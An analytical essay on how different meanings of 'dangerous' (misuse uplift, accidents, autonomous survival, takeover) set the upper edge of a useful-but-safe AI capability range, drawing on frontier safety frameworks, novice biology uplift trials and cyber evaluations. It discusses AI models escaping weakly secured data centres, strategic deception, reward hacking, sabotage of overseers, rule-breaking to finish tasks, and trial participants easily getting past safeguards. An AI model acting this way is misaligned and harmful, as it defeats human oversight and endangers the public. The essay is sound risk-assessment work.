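# How the meaning of "dangerous" decides where the useful but safe range of AI capability ends

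## What is the useful-but-safe range, and what sets its upper edge?

The useful-but-safe range is the span of artificial intelligence (AI) capability in which a system is strong enough to do the work people want from it but not yet dangerous. The idea comes from AI safety, the field that studies how advanced AI could cause severe harm and how to prevent it. Much of the concern in that field is about superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, and the alignment problem, which is how to build such systems and benefit from them without losing control. Some researchers doubt that human scientists can solve this problem alone in the time they have, so they would like help from AI systems that fall well short of superintelligence. Their plan depends on AI becoming good enough to help before it becomes good enough to do catastrophic damage.

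The range has a lower edge, where AI becomes useful enough, and an upper edge, where it becomes too dangerous. People who agree on every fact about a model can still disagree about whether it lies above the upper edge, because "dangerous" has several meanings. It could mean, for example, that the model can talk a novice through making a pathogen, or that it can escape its developer's servers and keep itself running. AI may not reach both abilities at the same time.

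### Why anyone wants an AI of this kind

In *AI for AI safety*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2025) bases the case for such systems on two feedback loops. In the capabilities loop, AI speeds up the research that makes AI more capable, and the stronger systems speed it up further. In the safety loop, people apply AI labour that they can already use safely to three tasks: making new levels of capability safe to develop, tracking how much risk each level brings, and holding development back when necessary. Success makes it safe to use stronger AI, which can do more of this work. The outcome depends on which loop runs faster. If AI labour accelerates capability research while safety research still depends on human labour, Carlsmith expects capability to outpace control quickly, unless developers show great restraint.

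The first use Carlsmith has in mind is automated alignment research, in which AI systems propose ways of making AI safe, criticise the proposals, run the experiments and interpret the results. AI could also find and close security holes so that a rogue system has fewer places to go, watch for rogue activity, develop cheap diagnostics and faster vaccines against engineered disease, improve forecasts, or help rivals negotiate agreements they can verify. These jobs may require different levels of ability, so the lower edge of the range depends on the job. Carlsmith says, for example, that AI might become useful for coordination earlier than for alignment research.

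The width of the range matters because it affects how long developers spend inside it. At a steady pace of progress, that time equals the width divided by the speed at which capability grows, so a range that lasts four years at one pace lasts one year at four times the pace. The width also matters for the timing of a pause. Suppose governments and companies can hold back AI development only once, and only for a while. A pause before the range mainly gives human researchers more time, and a pause beyond it leaves people working with systems that could overpower them. A pause inside the range lets developers put a large amount of AI labour into safety. Carlsmith does not treat this argument as conclusive. Early restraint may build the habits and institutions that make later restraint easier, and a promise to keep going until the last moment gives people reason to doubt that anyone will stop.

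Leahy and co-authors, whom Carlsmith quotes, see an "ordering error" in any plan to have AI help with alignment, because people must solve alignment before they can safely use AI for that purpose. *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025) argues that there may be no period in which AI can do safety research but powerful agents are not yet at work across the economy, because capabilities are uneven, industries adopt AI at different rates, and several developers compete. In that case, one laboratory could still have a useful-but-safe system, but it would be doing its safety work in a world already full of powerful AI.

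### The "sweet spot" and its two conditions

Carlsmith calls his version of the range the "AI for AI safety sweet spot" and gives it two conditions. First, frontier AI systems, the most capable of their day, must be able to improve safety work radically if people manage to draw that ability out. Second, given people's countermeasures, those systems must not have the option of disempowering humanity. A countermeasure is anything the developer or the wider world does to remove harmful options from an AI or an attacker, such as tight monitoring inside the company, patched software outside it, or a stock of vaccines.

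A footnote specifies that the systems must have no option for disempowering humanity that would succeed "with non-trivial probability". A system with a vanishingly small chance of success therefore still falls inside the sweet spot, though Carlsmith puts no number on "non-trivial". A system may also meet the safety condition because it does not make and carry out plans of its own.

Because the phrase about countermeasures is part of the definition, the upper edge depends on a model's security as well as its capabilities. Suppose a model would need to escape its data centre to take over, and could copy itself out of one with weak security but not one with strong security. The same model would be inside the sweet spot in the secure data centre and outside it in the weak one. Carlsmith argues that better countermeasures widen the range and that AI labour can help build them, so work done inside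 the range can enlarge it. But near the top of the range, AI systems may lack a path to takeover only because the countermeasures hold, so one failure could suddenly put a system outside the range without any new training.

He calls the range beyond the upper edge the "spicy zone", where people rely on AI systems choosing not to take over. On some views, there is no useful but safe range at all.

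### Four notions of danger

The useful-but-safe range is based on a single definition of danger, AI takeover. Company rules and laws often define danger differently, and at least four definitions are in use.

Misuse means that a person sets out to do harm and the AI helps, even if the AI has no aims of its own. *Risk Areas*, a short guide to the structure of AI risk, describes the driver as "The user is an adversary". The relevant measure is uplift, which is how much the AI raises that person's chance of causing harm over a stated baseline, such as the same person with an internet search engine.

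An accident happens when an AI makes a mistake in a complicated real-world situation and causes harm it did not predict. The International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) points out that AI agents act directly instead of producing text for a person to review, so people have less opportunity to step in before a mistake does damage.

Uncontrolled survival means that an AI can obtain resources, run copies of itself and adjust to obstacles without human help. Researchers call this ability autonomous replication and adaptation. Such a system might be very hard to switch off but unable to do much beyond keeping itself running.

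An AI has takeover capability if some course of action open to it would disempower humanity with non-trivial probability, given the countermeasures in place. This requires much more than survival. In an earlier essay of the same series, Carlsmith makes a related distinction between local and global vulnerability. An AI might be able to manipulate its own training so that its goals survive unchanged, yet have no way to escape, let alone take over the world. People would then be locally vulnerable to that system but would face no serious risk of losing control completely.

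Each meaning of "dangerous" needs its own threat model, a specific account of who or what causes the harm, how, and what they need to do it. For misuse, an analyst might start with a novice who has a grudge and no laboratory training, and ask which missing skill the AI supplies. For takeover, the analyst starts with the AI itself and the defences that keep it from gaining power. Testing the same AI for these two dangers can therefore require almost entirely different tests.

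### A formal picture

Let d stand for the notion of danger, E for the setting in which a system operates, and t for the tolerance, the highest level of risk that people accept. Let R_d(c, E) be the risk of harm of kind d from a system of capability c in setting E. The upper edge is then

c*(d, E, t) = the highest c for which R_d(c, E) ≤ t.

This refines a simpler model from Carlsmith (2025), in *Paths and waystations in AI safety*. He places AI systems on a single scale of capability and marks two points for each developer: the most powerful system it has built or deployed so far (its "capability frontier") and the most powerful it could build or deploy safely (its "safety range"). The developer's task is to keep the frontier within the range. His footnotes allow for d and t. Carlsmith focuses on loss of control but says the model extends to other risks that grow with capability, and it works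 with any fixed safety standard, such as a given probability of failure.

Changing d, E or t moves the upper edge even if the model stays the same. The effect of tolerance is the easiest to see, because older industries have put numbers on it. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) defines risk as the likelihood and severity of harm taken together, and gives examples from other industries. For British nuclear plants, a risk of death to a member of the public above one in 10,000 per plant-year counts as unacceptable, and a risk below one in a million as broadly acceptable. In American aviation, the probability of a failure that would prevent safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. Suppose, for illustration, that the risk from AI rose tenfold with each step up in capability. The two British limits differ by a factor of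 a hundred, so they would put the upper edge two steps apart for the same danger and defences.

No agreed number exists for AI. Choosing one means deciding how to weigh harms against benefits, how much the cost of precautions should count, and what to do when all of these are uncertain. Koessler and colleagues regard these as value judgements and think regulators have the best claim to make them.

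The setting includes an AI system's immediate surroundings, which Bengio and colleagues describe by three features: how critical the systems it touches are, what access it has to the outside world, and what it has permission to do. A model with a cloud computing account has opportunities to copy itself that a customer-service chatbot lacks. The setting also includes who may use the model, who holds its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, which anyone who has them can use to run it), and the state of the wider world. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) hypothesizes that wars between lesser powers raise the expected harm from loss of control, because armed forces become more likely to deploy unreliable AI, or to give it risky powers, where people are least able to detect and correct a failure. If so, the outbreak of such a war lowers the upper edge for models that already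 exist.

The four notions of "dangerous" give four different risk curves for d, and there is no reason to expect them all to cross the tolerance at the same capability. How far apart they cross is largely an empirical question.

The idea of a single upper edge holds only if risk rises steadily with capability. If risk rises, falls and rises again, the acceptable levels of capability form separate ranges, and the highest acceptable level may lie above a range that is too dangerous. Accident risk may well follow this pattern, since a more competent system can make fewer mistakes. Carlsmith's analogy of an expedition into a dark cave with patches of toxic slime allows for this, because the explorers can either melt the slime before they go on or steer around it.

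### What a model can do, what it tends to do, and what safeguards leave over

In their report's glossary, Bengio and colleagues define capability as the tasks a system can perform and how competently it performs them in specific conditions. Propensity is what a system tends to do with that ability. For example, most people could rob a shop but have no inclination to. They argue in the same report that AI can escape human control only if it has sufficient capability, has a propensity to use it harmfully, and operates in a setting that provides the opportunity.

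The sweet spot's safety condition doesn't depend on an AI's propensities. Even if an AI in the sweet spot has bad motives, people are safe from takeover because it has no promising way to act on them. This is much of the condition's appeal, since motives are hard to check. Propensity does matter for misuse, however. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, and a model that reliably refuses gives a criminal less help than its knowledge would otherwise allow. But a thief who steals the weights can train the refusals away, so whether a model's tendency to refuse lowers the risk depends on the setting, in this case on how well the developer guards the weights.

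Refusal training is one kind of safeguard, a measure the developer takes to limit harm from a model. Others are classifiers that screen requests and answers, monitoring, and checks on who the users are. Inherent risk is the risk before any safeguards, and residual risk is what remains after them. A model's inherent risk can be past the upper edge while its residual risk is well below it, so calling a model "dangerous" means little unless we know which risk the speaker means. Koessler and colleagues note that the European Union's AI Act requires the systems it classes as high-risk to have an acceptable residual risk. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) reproduces similar rules from one developer, which assesses residual risk after its tests and mitigations and reserves its "critical" level for a model that would "uniquely enable" one of its threat scenarios. The company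 wants to avoid inferring too much risk from a particular capability alone.

Rules of this sort are called frontier safety frameworks. In them, a developer links capability thresholds, or described levels of ability, to the protections it will then put in place. The best known are Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework. Koessler and colleagues explain that the limits are written in terms of capability, even though people care about risk, because estimates of AI risk are still highly unreliable and evaluators can test capability more easily. They recommend that a company first state how much risk is too much (t), for example that the chance of criminals using its AI to cause a certain amount of damage must not rise by more than a set number of percentage points. The company then models how capability leads to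 harm to estimate the risk (R_d), and works out the capability at which risk would pass the limit (c*) and the protections that would keep it below. It relies mainly on that capability threshold in its daily decisions.

This indirect approach has two weaknesses. First, tests of capability and propensity are immature. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) finds emerging support for strategic deception and for reward hacking (exploiting loopholes to score well without doing the task), while evidence on whether models understand their own situation remains highly contested. The review rates the overall case for loss of control as weak, but it attributes this rating to the state of the tests and explicitly warns against reading it as evidence of low risk. Second, a threshold worked out for vetted users of a closely guarded model is the wrong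 one for an anonymous public. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) criticizes the three companies' frameworks for specifying what developers must do as capability rises but including little about who may obtain that capability.

### Whose line?

In the comments on Carlsmith's sweet-spot essay, the AI alignment researcher John Wentworth objected that the "safety range" is ambiguous. He was less troubled by the single line of capability, which he called an obvious oversimplification but reasonable for a toy model. The safety range could mean the most capable AI that a company could deploy safely if it did everything right by the best current understanding, though he thinks no company of more than about ten people ever does so in a new field. It could mean the most capable AI the company could deploy safely under realistic assumptions about how well its staff coordinate. Or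 it could mean the most capable AI the company can, in practice, aim for and survive. These limits may be far apart. They also differ between developers, and humanity's survival depends on all of them. More broadly, Wentworth argued that the essay's categories fit the current debate about AI better than they fit future AI systems.

Carlsmith replied that his previous essay had already named most of these complications, including the many dimensions of capability, multiple developers, harms that differ in probability and severity, and the gap between what a developer can do safely and what it will do. He had tried richer schemes and decided that they sacrificed too much simplicity. He still found it natural to think that risk grows with frontier capability and that safety work has to keep up. With many dimensions, the line becomes a map, and the aim is to stay out of its unsafe regions.

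That is a fair defence of a sketch meant to explain a strategy, but it helps less when someone has to say where the edge lies. Wentworth's question about whose line is meant is a question about E, because the edge depends on which developer the setting includes. It is highest for a developer that makes no mistakes, lower for an ordinary one, and lowest for the least careful one with a comparable model. The problem of dimensions also remains. A model that is excellent at biology but poor at long-range planning could be past the edge for misuse and nowhere near it for takeover, and no single capability score would show both.

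## Where is the edge if danger means helping people do harm?

When someone misuses an AI, that person supplies the motive, the money and the physical work, and the AI has to supply only what the person lacks. The upper edge of the safe range therefore depends on uplift, which is how much the AI increases the person's ability to do harm.

### Four choices in one word

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) avoids "uplift" as a main term, partly because the word presumes an improvement that the evidence does not always support. It also has more than one meaning. In research on human performance, it covers any gain in someone's work with AI. In AI safety, it usually refers to a gain that could create or increase a risk. In that sense, uplift is the difference between two probabilities:

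U(c) = P(actor a causes harm h with an AI of capability c) − P(actor a causes harm h with baseline tools b).

The misuse edge is the highest c at which U(c) stays within some limit δ. Locating it requires choosing a, h, b and δ.

The actor matters because people lack different things. A virologist learns nothing from a clear explanation of sterile technique, but a student who wants to hurt people may need one. The harm matters because copying a known weapon takes less knowledge than designing a new one. The baseline matters because help is worth less to someone who could get most of it elsewhere. As for the limit, the same increase can look large or small depending on whether people express it as a ratio or a difference. If an AI raises someone's chance of success from one in 100,000 to four in 100,000, it has quadrupled the chance but added only three in 100,000.

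### The thresholds now in force

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (version 3.4, July 2026) has one threshold for known chemical and biological weapons and another for novel ones. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet Californian and European law, has three tiers for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) threats. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (version 3.1, 2026) has one "critical" level for CBRN threats and a lower "tracked" level for attacks that would do significant but not severe harm. The table compares the main thresholds on the four choices.

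| Threshold | Who gets the help | Harm | Baseline | How much help counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, known weapons | People with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree | Obtaining and using a chemical or biological weapon with catastrophic potential | Not stated | The model can "significantly help" |
| Anthropic, novel weapons | A team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from top programmes | Developing and using a new weapon with catastrophic potential | The best AI models of 2023 | The model replaces a world-leading specialist of whom there are perhaps hundreds |
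| OpenAI, CBRN Tier 2 | Anyone with a basic relevant technical background | Creating a known biological or chemical threat | Unlimited use of the tools available in 2021 | "Meaningful" help that enables them to do it |
| OpenAI, CBRN Tier 3 | An expert, or nobody | Developing a highly dangerous new threat, or a model with tools making a biological threat without human intervention | Not stated | The model enables the expert, or does the work itself |
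| Google, CBRN uplift level 1 | Actors with low to medium resources | Severe harm in the company's reference scenarios | No generative AI | Enough to add expected harm on a severe scale |

None of these thresholds puts a number on the increase. Words such as "significantly" and "meaningful" leave δ to the judgement of whoever applies the rule. That person also has to decide what to do when the tests are inconclusive. OpenAI reports that it has treated models as past a threshold without direct evidence that they had crossed it, because it could not rule this out. A company with that policy starts adding protections before its models reach the true edge, and the weaker its tests are, the earlier it starts.

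The thresholds also leave a gap in how they pair actors with harms. Anthropic and OpenAI pair people of modest training with known weapons, and experts with new ones. Neither pairing would fit well if a model gave a trained biologist substantial help with a known agent but was too hard for a novice to use, although OpenAI places "minor uplift" to experts in its lowest tier. Google's wording is based on resources, so it could cover a trained person working alone.

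For cyberattacks, OpenAI again uses three tiers. A Tier 1 model helps no more than public resources do, or gives material technical help with known attack methods. A Tier 2 model gives small organisations substantial uplift by removing a bottleneck, for instance by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets. A Tier 3 model can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many hardened critical systems without human intervention, or can plan and carry out novel attacks given only a high-level goal. Uplift to a person is no longer the right measure at Tier 3, because the model carries out the attack itself. Google has one cyber level, which a model reaches when it helps with high-impact attacks enough to add expected harm on a severe scale.

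### How a later baseline raises the edge

As an invented example, suppose a novice has a 1% chance of making some weapon without generative AI, 2% with the best models of 2023, and 5% with the models anyone can use today. A company tolerates an increase of three percentage points. If it measures the increase from no generative AI, the edge is a 4% chance. The edge is 5% if it measures from the 2023 models and 8% if it measures from today's. A new model that raises the novice's chance to 6% would be too dangerous by the two older baselines but acceptable by the newest. The edge therefore rises as the baseline tools improve, even though the new model and the weapon are the same.

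The three fixed baselines have different dates, but they may often lead to similar judgments. Language models were weak in 2021, so OpenAI's baseline is close to Google's. Models from around 2023 may not have added much either. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review, cites an OpenAI test with 100 participants in which GPT-4 gave at most a mild and statistically non-significant advantage over the internet in planning biological threats. It also cites an exercise at the research institute RAND that found no significant difference between attack plans made with and without a language model. Neither result proves the gain was zero, and Anthropic applies its 2023 baseline to well-funded teams, who may get more out of a model than novices do.

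Using today's models as the baseline makes a much bigger difference. Google defines its thresholds against a world without generative AI, but when it decides whether to release a model that has crossed one, it may consider what other public models can already do. Google reasons that its own release probably adds little risk if another company's model is as capable and less well protected. Anthropic also used a present-day comparison in August 2026, when it wrote that its model Claude Fable 5 could give a malicious actor significant uplift, meaning capabilities the person "could not find anywhere else".

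The present-day comparison is reasonable for a single release, because withholding a model does little good if an equivalent is easily available. But it can fail over many releases. If each new model may add three percentage points to what existing models allow, ten releases in a row could add thirty points without any of them breaking the rule. A fixed baseline would catch this increase, but it would eventually put every new model past the edge, even when withholding the model would protect nobody. A company could avoid both problems by tracking total risk against a fixed date and using the present-day comparison only to decide what its next release would change.

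### What trials with novices have found

Two studies published in February 2026 compared novices who had AI with novices who had only the internet, which is close to Google's baseline. Their results look very different.

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested 57 people on eight sets of biology problems solvable at a computer. Ten participants had backgrounds in subjects such as English and philosophy, and they alternated between working with and without AI. The other 47 had technical backgrounds and could program, and most did one long task either with or without AI. Participants had up to 13 hours for the most involved problems, and those with AI could use several leading models of the time. The headline result, that novices with AI were 4.16 times more accurate (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87), is an odds ratio. Accuracy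 itself rose from about 5% to just over 17%, a little more than threefold.

The novices with AI beat experts using only the internet on three of the four problem sets for which the researchers had such expert scores. On a test of practical virology, for example, they scored 28%, against 22% for experts and 5% for novices without AI. AI gave no advantage on only one of the eight sets, a long virology design task. The researchers had given every participant the key scientific paper for that task, so the novices without AI already had much of what a model could have found for them. The models' safeguards did little to slow anyone down, and about 90% of the participants with AI showed no sign of difficulty getting past them.

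The laboratory study, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), is a randomised controlled trial by the nonprofit Active Site. It assigned 77 novices to use AI and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. Most were undergraduates, half came from biological fields, and none had more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the techniques. Anthropic and OpenAI have roughly this kind of person in mind for known weapons. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked in a real laboratory on five tasks that together stand in for making a virus from its genetic sequence. They received goals but no instructions. The AI group could use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the classifiers that normally block dangerous requests. The staff who assessed the results did not know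 which group each sample came from.

Four people in the AI group (5.2%) completed all three core tasks, against five in the internet group (6.6%). The AI group did better at growing cells: 69% succeeded, against 55% of the internet group, a difference just short of statistical significance. Among participants who attended at least 90% of the sessions, the difference was significant. The AI group also did better at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. When Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks in a statistical model after the fact, they estimated that AI multiplied success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

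That range matters more than the near-identical completion rates. The researchers had designed the trial assuming that 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group would finish. Forecasters also expected too many people to finish. Parry, Williams and colleagues had surveyed 30 people with strong forecasting records, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists for *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, and the average predictions were 12% for the internet group and 27% for the AI group. With so few finishers, the trial had only about a one-in-three chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. It is good evidence that mid-2025 models did not have a very large effect on novices, but weak evidence against a moderate effect.

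It is unclear whether an increase of 1.4 times crosses a company's threshold because, as Hong and colleagues point out, there is no consensus on how much novice uplift is meaningful. The answer also depends on whether the company waits for a demonstrated effect or wants to rule out a doubling. The main result does not demonstrate an effect, but it does not rule out a doubling either, because the plausible range includes 2.62.

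Anthropic has also run its own trials with novices. Zhang and colleagues report that the trials of Claude 3.7 and Claude 4 found notable uplift in planning how to acquire biological weapons, and that this contributed to the company's decision to put Claude Opus 4 under stricter protections. They add that earlier uplift studies often had only eight to ten participants.

### Why written and laboratory results diverge

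METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, notes that in early 2025 OpenAI's model o3 outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. But giving novices o3 and similar models in a laboratory helped few more of them succeed, if any.

The tests measure different things. Experts write benchmark questions, using the right technical terms and including the relevant facts. A novice at a laboratory bench has to notice what has gone wrong, describe it, judge the reply and ask a sensible next question. Hong and colleagues found that 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image to a model. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, which suggests that some of what they needed was easier to learn by watching. This kind of know-how, which people pick up through practice and struggle to put into words, is called tacit knowledge.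 OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*, from November 2026, adds that existing benchmarks use charts and images selected for scientific papers. Ordinary laboratory work produces failed experiments, ambiguous pictures and conflicting observations.

The two studies also count success differently. A score on a set of questions goes up with every question AI helps someone answer. Completing a workflow requires success at every stage, so if one stage stops nearly everyone, help with the other stages barely increases the number of people who finish. The intermediate steps in the Active Site trial can reveal that help, and they suggest that AI got people further along, though seldom to the end.

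*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), a reanalysis by RAND and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, casts doubt on the earlier interpretation that novices lacked manual skill, which no chatbot could give them. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans used the participants' conversations with the models and their laboratory notebooks to examine one stage, the choice of genetic material, which could be made entirely at a computer before any handling began. The original analysis had counted 56 people in the AI group as choosing correctly, of whom only 12 went on to succeed at the task. But many of the 56 had requested a mix of right and wrong materials and then used the wrong ones. By the new count, only 29 people had a design that could have worked, so the success rate at the hands-on stage may have been as high as 41%, compared with 21% under the old count.

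The people who chose correctly may also have been better at lab work, so 41% is probably too high for the group as a whole. Even so, the finding changes what the trial implies about later models, because they can give better advice even if that does little for poor lab technique. Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that held participants back and handle badly worded questions better. If so, the misuse edge for novices may be not far above the models that Active Site tested, and some current models may already have passed it. Only another trial could settle this. GovAI's *Five lessons from having helped run an AI-Biology RCT* recommends one every six months and warns that nobody yet knows whether such trials overstate or understate AI's effect in real life.

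Written tests have problems too. *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* (Ellison, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that many benchmark tasks no longer distinguish between models, and that recent gains were concentrated in difficult tasks that, in theory, matter most for real-world risk.

### People who already know what they are doing

A trained biologist has the hands-on lab skills that novices lack and can tell good advice from bad. Biologists therefore need less help from an AI to become dangerous and can get more out of it. But the best trials have tested novices. GovAI recommends piloting studies of expert uplift now, because they will be much harder to design and run than novice trials.

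Most of what is known about more capable users comes from developers. In one virology trial run by Anthropic, PhD-level biologists used Claude Mythos Preview, the model the company restricted in April 2026 because of its hacking ability. *Section 2*, a summary of the company's test results, reports that plans made with Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 critical failures, compared with 6.6 for Claude Opus 4.6 and 5.6 for Opus 4.5. No participant produced a complete protocol. These figures compare AI models with each other, so they show that models are improving but not how much they help compared with having no AI.

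Anthropic's verdicts have become less certain as its models have improved. In June 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5 had passed its threshold for known weapons but not the one for novel weapons, and called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It thought that, without safeguards, the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers. In September, Anthropic reached the same two conclusions about Mythos 5.1, again "with some uncertainty" about novel weapons. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) lists a change to the novel-weapons threshold since the previous report, so verdicts from different months may not be based on the same threshold.

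*Anthropic report* (Gounder, 2026) describes the company's September account of five cases in which scientists used Claude for risky biological research and Anthropic blocked them. Five cases are too few to give a rate of misuse, and the scientists may not have intended harm. But the cases show that trained scientists do use these models for risky work, and the randomised trials of novices cannot measure how much a model helps such people.

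### Finding software flaws and exploiting them

Biology trials are slow because someone has to grow the cells. In cybersecurity, evaluators can test the whole activity on a computer, and the model can often do the work alone. But the size of the uplift still depends on which part of an attack they measure. An attacker has to find a weakness in software and then build an exploit, a way of using it to make the software do something it should not.

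Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) examined the public evidence on the two abilities separately. For exploits, it combined about fifteen benchmarks into one index. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of three to thirteen months, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Claims that the two models were equal relied on an earlier version of Mythos Preview or on benchmarks where both models scored near the maximum. The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* also found significant improvement on simulated attacks with many steps. Epoch AI reports that Mythos Preview completed the full attack on one of the institute's simulated networks in three of ten attempts, and that no other model had completed it.

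The evidence on finding flaws is harder to interpret. Anthropic had given Mythos Preview to selected organisations to secure their own software. At 21 notable organisations, publicly recorded serious vulnerabilities exceeded the 2025 baseline by 142% in April and 262% in May. But the programme included up to $100 million in AI credits, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with the same spending. The maintainers of curl, a widely used and heavily audited program, had already scanned it with several AI tools, and Mythos Preview found only one more flaw, of low severity. Epoch AI concludes that the model is very good at finding flaws but that earlier models were too. Its practical advantage may be that it raises fewer false alarms and better judges which flaws matter.

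Epoch AI compared Mythos Preview with recent models. By that baseline, the increase in its ability to exploit flaws was large, and the increase in its ability to find them was uncertain. By OpenAI's 2021 baseline for biology, both increases would surely be very large, because no tool in 2021 did either job nearly as well. The claim that a model is "no better than existing AI at finding vulnerabilities" describes its marginal risk, which is the risk it adds to what is already available, but gives very little information about how much danger AI as a whole has added.

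### Is this the lowest of the edges?

There is a good argument that the safe range ends at a lower level of capability if danger means misuse than if it means anything else. An AI that helps a criminal can leave most of the planning, obtaining resources and overcoming resistance to the criminal, while one that survives on its own or takes over has to do these things largely by itself. Company assessments are consistent with this argument. Anthropic, for example, judged that Mythos 5 had passed the company's threshold for known weapons but was well below its human engineers at automated AI research, an ability that matters more for loss of control.

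The number of users strengthens the argument. If a service has 500 million users and one in a million would like to commit mass murder, that is 500 people. If the AI raises each one's yearly chance of success from 0.01% to 0.05%, the expected number of attacks rises from one every twenty years to one every four, even though the increase per person is too small for any trial to detect. The result depends mostly on the share of users who want to commit mass murder, which is made up here, and nobody has a good estimate of the real one.

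Sceptics reply that a lack of information is rarely what stops such people. An attacker also needs materials, equipment, a place to work, time, steady hands and the ability to avoid arrest. OpenAI similarly argues that the need for fissile material and specialised equipment is a serious physical barrier to building nuclear weapons, whatever information a chatbot provides. The Active Site trial supports the sceptics more than its headline suggests, because the researchers provided a stock of materials and a working laboratory, which a real attacker would have had to set up first. Even with these advantages, about 94% of participants did not complete the core tasks.

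Biosecurity researchers disagree about how long these barriers will last. Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, argue that the simplest route to biological misuse requires only foundational laboratory skills, so security professionals should not rely on attackers' inexperience as a safeguard. Automation could also do some of the handling. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* describes systems built on language models that plan and carry out physical experiments, and Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, describes a test of how much of a simulated laboratory workflow OpenAI's latest model can do by itself. An attacker would still need access to automated equipment, which its owners can refuse.

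The sceptics' argument is strongest for novices and biology. It is weaker for trained scientists, who may lack only specialist knowledge, and weaker still for cyberattacks, where a model can write and test the exploit itself. Part of the remaining disagreement is about δ. Suppose an attack requires success at planning, acquisition, production and release, and AI quadruples the chance of success at planning only. The overall chance also quadruples, but it remains very small if the other steps are very hard. A sceptic can cite the small chance and a worried official the fourfold increase without disagreeing about any fact.

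## Where is the edge if danger means accidents?

An accident is harm that neither the user nor the developer intended and that doesn't require the model to have a hostile goal. An AI that deletes a company's customer records because it mistook them for test data has caused an accident. The deletion would be misuse if a criminal had asked for it, and sabotage if the AI had done it to weaken the people overseeing it. Sabotage belongs with the danger of takeover.

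Accidents are hard to tell from sabotage in practice, because an AI may break a rule it has understood just to finish the job its user gave it. Such cases count as accidents here, since nobody wanted the result and the AI had no hostile goal. Companies may classify them differently. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), which assesses Claude Mythos Preview, covers actions that go against the company's intentions for the model, even if the added risk is only a side effect, but it excludes "honest mistakes". A low risk rating in such an assessment therefore doesn't show how much damage ordinary errors could do.

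### From cleaning robots to nuclear plants

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), by Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and colleagues, defines accidents as unintended and harmful behaviour that may emerge from the poor design of real-world AI systems. Its running example is a cleaning robot. If the robot's designers reward it only for moving a box across a room, it may knock over a vase on the way, because doing so doesn't reduce its reward. If they reward it for seeing no mess, it may switch off its vision. Habits it learned in an office may be dangerous on a factory floor. Even a fairly weak robot could cause any of these accidents.

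Research on automation had already shown that accidents also depend on the people around a machine. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out that designers automate what they can and leave human operators with the rest, including watching for faults. People are bad at watching when almost nothing goes wrong. They also lose the skills they would need to take over, because they seldom use them. Operators may therefore become less capable supervisors as the machine becomes more reliable.

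The sociologist Charles Perrow studied how faults spread. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), written after the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, he argued that serious accidents are all but inevitable in systems whose parts interact in ways nobody foresaw and where one failure sets off the next before anyone can step in. Extra safety devices do not always help, because they add more parts that can interact. If Perrow is right, the size of an AI accident may depend less on the original mistake than on what the AI had access to at the time.

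### Why a better model can cause more damage

The expected loss from accidents in a year is the product of four quantities:

expected loss = tasks × error rate × share of errors uncaught × loss per uncaught error.

A more capable model usually makes fewer errors. But people give it more tasks, trust it with more important ones, and check less of its work. The table uses invented numbers to show how these changes can combine, with capability increasing from system A to system D.

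| System | Tasks per year | Error rate | Share uncaught | Loss per uncaught error | Expected loss per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1,000 | 20% | 5% | $100 | $1,000 |
| B | 100,000 | 5% | 20% | $1,000 | $1 million |
| C | 1 million | 0.1% | 50% | $1,000 | $500,000 |
| D | 10 million | 0.01% | 90% | $100,000 | $90 million |

The error rate falls at every step, and D's is 2,000 times lower than A's. But the expected loss goes up, then down, then up again. If people tolerate a loss of up to $600,000 a year, A and C are acceptable and B and D are not. The safe range of capability then has a gap at B, so it has no single upper edge. A developer who knows only that C is safe might assume that anything weaker is safe too, and deploy B.

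Whether there is a gap depends on the loss limit. With a limit of $2 million a year, A, B and C all pass, and the only edge is between C and D. With a limit of $100,000, only A passes. The result also depends on whether the limit applies to the total loss or to the loss per task. Per task, the four systems lose $1, $10, $0.50 and $9, so D looks slightly safer than B even though its total loss is 90 times as high. The American aviation limit is per flight-hour, so it allows the total number of failures to grow with air traffic.

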